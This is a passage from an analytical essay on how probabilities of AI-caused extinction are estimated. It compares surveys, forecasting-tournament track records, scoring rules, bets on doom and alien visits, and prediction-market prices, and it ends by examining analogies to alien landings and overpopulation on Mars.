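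Surveys of AI researchers are broader, but less careful about probabilities. In the most quoted one, the organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that framing a question this way promotes the idea that AI could cause such outcomes.

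The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats did not dominate the replies. This is compatible with the 5% from the survey that asked directly about extinction, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something she thinks is nearly certain. But the 5% shouldn't be reported as though extinction were researchers' main worry.

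Expertise in AI also doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some new surveys don't collect probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes one in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could reasonably hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

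### The spread inside each group

A median doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree. The blogger titotal, who has done paid consulting for the Forecasting Research Institute, went through the XPT's individual answers in 2026. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. No probability can exceed 1, so the lowest must have been about one in 100 billion or less. That is thousands of times lower than the probability of a hostile alien arrival, which Turchin's reasoning puts at about one in 13 million.

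A very small probability is hard to defend because it allows almost no chance that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. An answer of exactly zero is worse, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so no evidence could change the answer.

The AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Their estimates for 2100 were closer together, ranging from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two outliers. Across experts and superforecasters together, the estimates for 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding zeros and the highest and lowest 5%.

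titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, offers several explanations. One is that probabilities have no natural floor. If you have to guess the population of Tanzania, you know it is above ten thousand and below a billion, so there is a limit to how wrong you can be. A guess at the probability of extinction can be wrong by any number of zeros.

Another explanation is what titotal calls humility bias. If you ask a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, he may reason that he knows little about volcanoes, that 99% confidence would be arrogant, and that he should therefore say 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Knowing little about an event is no reason to give it a 5% chance. titotal also gives the example of Vladimir Putin dying next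 year by slipping on a banana peel, which everyone can be sure is very unlikely even though nobody can calculate the probability.

This bias probably inflates some estimates of AI risk, especially those from people who have never thought about it. It's less of a concern for an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%, which he reached by multiplying the probabilities of stated premises.

### Percentages and odds

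In a survey of the public, the XPT organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, both close to the experts' answers.

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the organisers changed the question, asking people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before asking, they gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

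| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings give the low figure as one in 15 million and others as one in 30 million. The passage of the XPT report that titotal quotes contains both, one in 15 million for all causes and one in 30 million for AI. titotal's summary mistakenly compares the 5% for all causes with the one in 30 million for AI.

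A change of wording therefore moved the public's answer by a factor of more than half a million. By comparison, the XPT's experts and superforecasters, whose disagreement is considered sharp, differ by a factor of eight. The wording effect is even larger than the factor of 390,000 between the AI experts' 3% and the one in 13 million for a hostile alien arrival. Anyone who asks about AI in percentages and about aliens in odds could produce a huge difference from the wording alone.

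Neither of the public's answers for all causes makes sense as a constant rate. At one in 15 million every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, over twice as long as animals have existed. That figure is also 600 times lower than the superforecasters' median for natural causes alone. At 5% every 78 years, the chance of our species surviving its first 200,000 years would have been about one in 10^57. The 5% is defensible if most of the danger is new, as people worried about AI and nuclear weapons say it is. New dangers don't make one in 15 million more plausible, because they can only add to the risk.

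AI's share of the total hardly changed. It was two-fifths of the public's estimate of extinction risk when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. These shares come from dividing one median by another, which is crude, but the same calculation gives 38% for the XPT's superforecasters and 50% for its experts. People seem to have a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of the dangers is.

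The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples shown beforehand, so we can't tell which one mattered. Odds may remind people of lotteries, while percentages in everyday life nearly always lie between 1 and 99. Or the examples, which included lightning and future presidents, may have shifted the answers towards one in a million. A commenter on the XPT announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group the odds format with more common examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

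It is not yet known whether the effect extends to experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, giving a personal view in the same discussion, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on these topics and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. The commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of half a million could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answer a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, the medians would be about one in 260,000 and one in 330,000, which would make the experts the less worried group.

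### AI and aliens in one poll

Ordinary opinion polls usually ask for words instead of numbers. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, including both AI and aliens. These shares called each one at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity:

| Cause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% |
| World war | 67% |
| An act of God | 62% |
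| AI | 44% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

In the poll, 44% of the public called AI a likely end for humanity, and a quarter said the same of an alien invasion. As with the survey of astrobiologists, these are shares of people, not credences. They don't imply that AI extinction is 1.8 times as probable as an alien invasion, or that either has a probability above 20%. A sceptic who uses the figure for aliens to discount the one for AI is therefore reading too much into the poll, as is a worried writer who replies that AI scored well above aliens.

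The answers can't be credences above one half, either. Since 70% chose nuclear weapons and 62% chose an act of God, at least 32% chose both. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so if "likely" meant more likely than not, and the two causes are separate, nearly a third of the sample would be contradicting themselves. It's more charitable to suppose that many people used "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it". The questions about causes also had no deadline.

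Naming a cause seems to make people more worried, too. Early in the poll, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% said the same about AI causing it, and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, which also makes a detailed story about an AI disaster seem more likely than a less detailed one.

More recent polls show more alarm about AI, but they don't repeat the comparison with aliens. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure in the 2023 poll was 44%, but the two polls had different questions.

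In mid-September 2026 the firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned a few days earlier with a warning about extinction, and the heavy news coverage may have affected the answers. The answers also depend on how people interpret words like "moderate". People might call a 30% risk of rain ruining a picnic moderate, but many would call a 1% risk of everybody dying a good deal worse than that.

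### Asking better questions

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. An interviewer can ask each person for both a percentage and odds, in random order. If someone says 2% and later 1 in 100,000, the interviewer can tell her that 2% is 1 in 50 and ask which figure she would use to price a bet. If she can't choose, the accurate record of her credence is the whole range.

Include some rare risks whose probabilities are known, without revealing the answers, and at least one claim that the respondent is likely to think absurd. Suppose two people answer like this:

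| Question | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Dying from lightning (true figure about 1 in 300,000) | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hostile alien arrival by 2100 | 1% | 1 in 5 million |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 2% | 2% |

Both people give 2% for AI. But the first overestimates lightning by a factor of 3,000 and seems to use 1% for anything she considers unlikely, so you can infer little from her 2% except that AI worries her slightly more than aliens do. The second can use very small numbers but chose not to for AI, so her 2% is much more likely to be what she believes, though it could still be wrong.

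Any examples shown to respondents should cover common events as well as rare ones, and the published results should list the examples. The questions about the three claims should also use the same format. If the question about aliens has a deadline and the one about AI doesn't, or if only one of them uses lightning as an example, the answers aren't comparable. The question about the simulation hypothesis can't have a deadline, but it can otherwise match the others.

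Surveys that ask for very small probabilities should report the median, the spread, and how many people answered zero. If nine forecasters put a risk at one in a million and a tenth puts it at 30%, their median is one in a million but their mean is about 3%, the same as for ten forecasters who all say 3%. A reader who sees only the median or only the mean will misunderstand what the group thinks.

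## Checking forecasts against track records and bets

People face no penalty for giving a careless answer to a survey about extinction. The usual ways to hold forecasters accountable are to grade them on questions whose answers we now know and to ask them to bet. Both methods work well for elections, less well for AI extinction and alien visitors, and hardly at all for the simulation hypothesis.

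### The tournament's first results

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and a forecast of zero for an event that happens scores infinity.

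Among the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the biggest surprises in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given in 2022 to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
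| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the Olympiad question is treated as a simple yes or no, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast receives a logarithmic penalty of 3.77 and the experts' 8.6% forecast receives 2.45. The difference of 1.32 is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts (8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7). Comparing two forecasters by their logarithmic penalties is therefore the same as updating on which of them has the better understanding of the world.

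Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. This overstates the evidence because all four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' median forecast was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So we can't correct the forecasts by assuming that both groups always underestimate new technology.

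Participants did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will also score well on extinction every year until extinction happens.

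Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, which is the most important result for anyone choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, since 38 questions can't measure skill very precisely, but it does mean neither side can currently claim to have the better forecasters.

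Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* before these results were available. They had little confidence in any of the XPT's risk estimates, but said that if we had to rely on some, we should use the superforecasters', because past research had found that trained forecasters predict better than subject experts. The XPT's results now weaken that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI results.

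The experts' better record on milestones doesn't show that they are right about extinction. The sceptics and the concerned group found when they worked together that people can agree powerful AI is coming and still disagree about whether it will kill us.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the original tournaments, where superforecasters earned their reputation, used questions that the designers judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming true. Questions outside that range would have been so easy that they would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock and his colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. This is a significant concession, because Tetlock helped to create superforecasting.

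More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, it will be only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

We will learn even less from the extinction forecasts themselves. The chance that humanity is still here in 2101 is 99.62% on the superforecasters' median and 97% on the experts', a likelihood ratio of 1.03. If humanity does survive, somebody who was undecided between the two forecasts would still be almost as undecided.

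### Could anyone catch an inflated 1%?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record could not reveal that a forecaster habitually exaggerates the probabilities of very unlikely events.

In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. So does G, except that G never goes below 1%, and gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but how many questions would each have to answer before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score? Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is on the order of a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. (They leave out the constants. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion, which makes their point slightly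 stronger.)

The numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores comes from luck and from how predictable the questions were, which can hide a small difference in skill.

The obvious remedy is to give them the same questions. F and G then make identical forecasts on the 99% of questions whose true probability is above 1%, so those questions cancel out exactly. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. For the logarithmic score, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error, which requires

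N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000 questions.

For the Brier score, the advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, which gives N ≈ 81,000 questions. That is still a lot, but it is less than a ten-millionth of the trillion.

Nearly all of those questions are wasted, because only one in a hundred is about a tail probability. If every question has a true chance below 1%, the totals fall to roughly 1,100 questions for the logarithmic score and 800 for the Brier score.

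| Test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About a trillion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect, and the rival forecaster used for comparison doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rival who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance would have been almost certain that none would happen, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 in the rival's favour. If she had given each event 3% instead, 100 events without a single occurrence would produce about the same ratio.

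So the general claim that exaggerated tail risks are undetectable is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a total score over everyday questions won't reveal the exaggeration, because someone can score well on elections and inflation while forecasting rare events badly. But an organiser could grade rare events separately, by asking about hundreds of unlikely events in different fields, such as a named bank failing this month or a large earthquake striking a particular region. This would extend the previous section's test with lightning and alien arrivals, and would show whether someone writes 1% whenever she means "hardly ever".

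No such set of questions exists for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. Three hundred forecasts about AI disasters in the same decade wouldn't be independent, since they would all depend on how capable AI becomes and how well people control it. We therefore have to rely on forecasting skill carrying over from banks and earthquakes to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would rightly ignore the record. A record on tail questions would be more relevant than one on elections, because it would at least rule out careless use of small probabilities, but it wouldn't show whether a particular argument about AI was sound.

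Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset, so they think it is rational for someone with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the forecast with the best expected score is the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But 0.5% is also her correct credence, for the reasons given in the discussion of 'Dissolving' AI Risk, so the scoring rule rewards the right forecast here, even though it is close to the top of her range.

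Their objection to the XPT's substitute for outcomes, which is to reward people for predicting each other's forecasts, is better. This method has worked in some real cases, such as estimating the effects of Covid-19 policies. But now that the tournament's medians are public, a future participant could score well by repeating them. If the next tournament shows more agreement, that may be partly because participants have read the results of the last one.

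Some claims about aliens have a track record. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, says he has been documenting predictions of imminent proof of alien visits since 1992. If proof had had a 10% chance of arriving in each of the 33 years to 2025, there would have been only a 3% chance of seeing none. The lack of proof is therefore evidence against repeated claims that disclosure is about to happen, though not against the view that aliens are here but will never be found. It also has no bearing on the simulation hypothesis, which makes no predictions that a judge could grade.

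### Betting on aliens

A bet can reveal a credence that a survey misses, because being wrong costs money. In July 2023 Yudkowsky bet $150,000 against $1,000 that no UFO sightings had an exotic explanation. His opponent, an anonymous LessWrong user, paid the $1,000 immediately. Yudkowsky owes the $150,000 if, within five years, the evidence shows that some UFOs have a truly strange explanation, such as aliens, time travellers or the supernatural. The bet covers only objects seen before 19 July 2023, so that a secret aircraft designed by a future AI wouldn't count.

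If p is the chance that Yudkowsky loses, he breaks even when

1,000 × (1 − p) = 150,000 × p,

which gives p = 1/151, or about 0.66%. His credence should therefore be below that. It might be very far below, since he said $150,000 was as much as he cared to stake at his level of wealth. Another person offered the same user odds of 50 to 1 while saying that the real odds were more than 1,000 to 1, because he thought people shouldn't bet more than they could bear to lose. We can read an upper limit from such bets, but not an estimate.

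The limit also applies to a narrower event than "aliens are here". If you have a 5% credence in hidden visitors, as in the example based on Vinding's argument, but think there is only a 1% chance of anyone proving it within five years if they exist, your chance of losing is 0.05%, so you should gladly take Yudkowsky's side. Even someone who would concede the bet as soon as her credence reached 50% is fairly safe if she starts at 0.5%, because her present credence has to equal the average of her possible future ones, so the chance of it ever reaching 50% can't be more than 1%.

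Robin Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan made a smaller bet in 2021. Hanson paid Caplan $10, and if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth during their lifetimes, he will pay Hanson $10,000, plus 5% for each year since 2021 (Econlib, 2021). The yearly increase roughly compensates Hanson for waiting, so the break-even probability is about 0.1%. But Hanson may have paid the $10 as a friendly joke, and he doubts that aliens are visiting now. The bet also depends on what would convince Caplan, who wants to see the aliens himself, or technology he can't imagine humans making. Failing that, he would accept long, high-quality video confirmed by several major news outlets. A reader pointed out that hardly anyone but a close friend could agree to let Caplan decide whether he has lost.

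Shermer and Avi Loeb avoided that problem by appointing judges. In late 2025 Loeb accepted Shermer's $1,000 bet that no one will confirm a discovery of alien visitors or alien technology by the end of 2030. According to Skeptic, Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm such a discovery. They placed the bet through Long Bets, a registry for public predictions. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that the registry requires even odds and sends the winnings to charity.

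Loeb's acceptance of even odds doesn't show that his credence is above 50%, as it normally would, because even if he loses, the money goes to the foundation behind the Galileo Project, his own search for alien technology. He gets publicity and funding for his research even if he thinks his chance of winning is 1%. In his published argument for the bet, he gives no probability, but says that the search has only just started and that optimism can be self-fulfilling.

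Appointing judges also makes a bet depend on what can be confirmed. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Covid-19 caused far more than that, but nobody had proved that it came from a laboratory, so Long Bets declared Pinker the winner. A bet on aliens likewise depends on what institutions confirm, which could differ from the truth for a long time.

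### Why bets on doom have to be paid in advance

Nobody can collect on an ordinary bet on extinction, so in January 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed on a bet that pays the pessimist first, while the money can still be used. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

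In effect, the bet is a loan that the pessimist doesn't expect to repay. Suppose someone offers you £100 now in exchange for £200 in four years, adjusted for inflation, unless the world has ended. Money can earn 5% a year above inflation elsewhere, so £100 now is worth £100 × 1.05⁴, or about £122, in four years. If p is your credence that the world will end first, your expected repayment is £200 × (1 − p). You benefit only if

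200 × (1 − p) < 122, so p > 39%.

A person who gives doom a 10% chance would expect to lose money by taking this bet. The person on the other side, if he also earns 5% elsewhere, expects to gain as long as he puts the risk below 39% and trusts the first person to pay.

Below are three public bets on roughly these terms, in which Caplan and Vasco Grilo bet against doom and Yudkowsky and Greg Colbourn bet on it. The last two columns give the credence above which the worried side gains, at two real interest rates:

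| Bet | Paid now | Owed if the world survives | Length | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 35% | 6% |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 45% | Over 39% |

In the first row, the credence needed to accept the bet depends heavily on the interest rate. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Unless we know what return Yudkowsky could have earned on the money, we can't tell whether accepting the bet required a credence of 6% or 35%.

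Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. At Colbourn's request, Grilo sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Grilo calculated that he would match stock market returns if he received 60% of the promised repayment, and he expected to receive about 90%.

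Several people told Colbourn he had made a bad bet even by his own standards. With a €10,000 bank loan at 5%, he would owe about €12,000 instead of €20,000 if the world survived, and nothing if it didn't. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and thought the campaign needed the money immediately. Those reasons are sensible, but someone with the same reasons might have accepted these terms with a credence well below 40%.

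The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who sets aside enough money to repay the bet gains very little from it, because he can't spend that money, but if he spends everything he may be unable to repay. The optimist is therefore lending to someone who has less reason than most to save for the 2030s. Colbourn looked into using his house as security and was told that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract.

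In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and argues that pessimists who took their own view seriously obviously would. This argument has some force against someone who is 90% sure everyone will be dead by 2030. But even she may care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying herself, and she may not want to leave her family in debt if she turns out to be wrong. Similarly, paying into a pension in the 1960s didn't mean that someone's fear of nuclear war was insincere.

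People's refusal to take Caplan's bet doesn't show whether they really believe more typical estimates, such as a 3% or 10% risk this century. Suppose you think there is a 3% chance of the world ending within four years, which is a far higher risk than 3% by 2100. The fair repayment on £100 rises from £122 to £125, equivalent to an interest rate of 5.8% instead of 5%. Few people would reorganise their finances for 0.8 percentage points, and a lender would charge a stranger more than that for the risk of default.

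It is easier to bet on an outcome that both sides would survive. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that AI would cause explosive economic growth. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The odds imply a 20% chance, so the three should think growth this fast is more likely than that. Their estimate might need to be well above 20%, because an extra dollar is worth less in a world that has suddenly become much richer.

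An official statistic will settle this bet, and the winners will be able to spend the money. But the bet is about what AI can do for the economy, and someone could take either side whatever they think about whether people will stay in control.

Another suggestion is to bet on whether protective laws will pass, such as a moratorium on new data centres. Someone worried about AI would expect to live longer if the law passed, so money would be more useful to her in that case, and she might pay more for the bet than her credence justifies. The price would then reflect her fear of AI as well as her forecast of whether the law will pass.

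### What a market price includes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Traders usually read a price of 7 cents as a 7% chance, but this can be badly wrong for very unlikely events.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the US government discloses the existence of aliens within a year. Its price could stay near 4 cents even if every trader were certain that there would be no disclosure. To push the price down, somebody has to buy "No", which pays $1 if there is no disclosure. When "Yes" costs 4 cents, "No" costs about 96 cents, so the buyer earns about 4.2% in a year. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, nobody has a reason to push the price of "Yes" below about 3.8 cents.

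With r as the yearly return available elsewhere and t as the number of years left, this floor is

1 − 1/(1 + r)^t.

At a 4% interest rate, if traders thought there was no chance of disclosure, the price would be 3.8 cents with a year to go, 1.9 cents with six months and 0.3 cents with one month. If they thought there was a 1% chance, the one-year price would be about 4.8 cents instead of 3.8. So traders could think the chance is close to zero when the price is 4 cents, and anyone who reads that price as a 4% chance may be mistaking the interest rate for a probability.

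Traders on Polymarket have tested this with a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet $3.3 million on it during the year, most of it on "No". According to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know*, insiders call such a contract the "Jesus bond". When "Yes" was priced at 4%, betting "No" returned about as much as US government debt.

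Sometimes cash is worth much more than 4% a year to traders. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* describes a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky in the 2024 presidential election. Its price rose from 0.3% in late October to about 1.5% on election day, although her chance of winning was about 0.1%. Holders of "No" were selling because they needed the cash for other election bets. Anyone who had bought "Yes" in October could sell it for five times the price, even though Harris was no more likely to win.

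Exchanges can lower the floor by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in some long-running markets, and Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* reports that Polymarket's competitor Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, Kalshi's payment cuts the one-year floor from 3.8 cents to about 0.7. You therefore need to know an exchange's interest policy to interpret a price of 3 or 4 cents.

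Real markets on alien disclosure have traded well above the floor. *Strangest Prediction Markets in 2026* (Humphries, 2026) describes how they attracted much more money after President Trump ordered the release of government UFO files in February 2026. On 6 May, Orrery's *Will the US confirm that aliens exist before 2027?* (2026) recorded a "Yes" price of 18 cents on Polymarket, after $26.5 million of trading. With under eight months left, interest at 4% could explain only about 2.5 cents of that price. DeFi Rate's *Will Trump Confirm Aliens Exist Before 2027?* shows Polymarket at 15.5% and Kalshi at 16.0% at another point that spring, so the high price wasn't limited to one exchange.

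Polymarket's *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?* later listed "Yes" at 7 cents and "No" at 94 cents for the same deadline of 31 December. An earlier contract with a 30 June deadline had already settled as "No". Part of the fall from 18 cents to 7 came from the deadline getting closer. If the chance of disclosure were the same every day, a contract worth 18 cents in early May would be worth 7 by early October even if nobody had learned anything.

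With less than six months left, the floor was below 2 cents, so interest can't explain the 7 cents either. The contract's rules may explain more. The contract pays out if the president, any member of the cabinet, any member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any federal agency definitively states that extraterrestrial life or technology exists. A careless remark by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency or an announcement that NASA had found microbes on Mars might be enough. The price covers all of these possibilities, and only a small part of it can reflect the chance that aliens have visited in spacecraft.

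The same kind of market would err in the opposite direction on AI extinction, pricing it too low. A "Yes" contract would pay out only after everyone was dead, so even a trader who put the probability at 30% would have no reason to hold one to the end. Apart from the interest floor and the hope of selling to someone else, the contract would be worth nothing. If alien disclosure traded at 7 cents and AI extinction at 1 cent, the prices would not show that traders thought alien disclosure was more likely.

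No market could settle a contract on the simulation hypothesis. Caplan and Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in their 2017 bet. Caplan wins if people still seem to be running around on the surface of the Earth in 2030, "irrespective of simulation arguments".

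## Judging whether the comparison with aliens or simulations is fair

Surveys, track records and bets haven't produced a probability of AI catastrophe that both sides accept, so people often argue by analogy. They describe a case where nearly everyone agrees, such as an alien ship approaching Earth, and ask us to draw the same conclusion about AI. The case is often easy to agree on because the story settles something still in dispute about AI. We can find it by writing the analogy out as an argument and looking for a premise that is true in the story only because the storyteller says so.

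### An alien landing without evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor's 80% forecast of an alien landing illustrates an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A probability deserves no weight unless there is good evidence behind it.
2. There is no good evidence behind the published probabilities of AI extinction.
3. Those probabilities therefore deserve no weight in policy.

The alien landing is a good example of the first premise. It can't support the second, because Narayanan and Kapoor made up a forecast with no evidence behind it. They argue for the second premise in the rest of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and anyone who finds those arguments weak has no reason to change their mind because of the alien example.

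The forecast also sounds absurd because a landing is so unlikely to begin with. If the same two people gave an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and no reasons, you might still take an umbrella. Turchin's rate of at most one hostile arrival in a billion years implies a chance of at most one in 100 million over ten years, and raising that to 80% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 400 million. Someone who starts with a 1% credence in AI extinction would need a ratio of about 400 to reach 80%. That is still a lot to expect from an unsupported forecast, but ordinary evidence could add up to it.

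The example does refute the rule that a number deserves respect simply because it is a number. This applies to low figures as much as high ones, so a sceptic who puts the risk at one in ten million also needs to give reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what governments can justify. They say a policymaker who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public, unlike someone giving a tip for the Kentucky Derby.

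The example of an election forecaster who predicts an alien landing illustrates a different argument. It holds that nobody's track record counts on AI extinction, because forecasting skill doesn't carry over to very different questions and AI extinction is very different from anything we can grade forecasters on. The example makes that last claim look obvious, because elections have nothing to do with aliens. But AI extinction is only partly different from questions we can grade. A good record on AI milestones should count for something on whether very capable AI is coming, but for very little on whether people could control it.

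### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who built AI at Google and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he said in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He had already told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" from the technology of the day to the dangers Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he accepted that robots might become intelligent some day. A year later he said that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years (Stanford GSB, 2017).

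Ng argues that we shouldn't spend time on a problem that can't arise until long after several earlier steps, none of which anyone has taken. Comparing AI catastrophe to overpopulation on Mars builds in that long delay without any argument for it. The comparison also builds in a problem that would grow slowly and in plain sight, and that people could stop at any point by no longer moving there. Someone who rejects Ng's timetable would still have to argue about whether an AI catastrophe would give that much warning.

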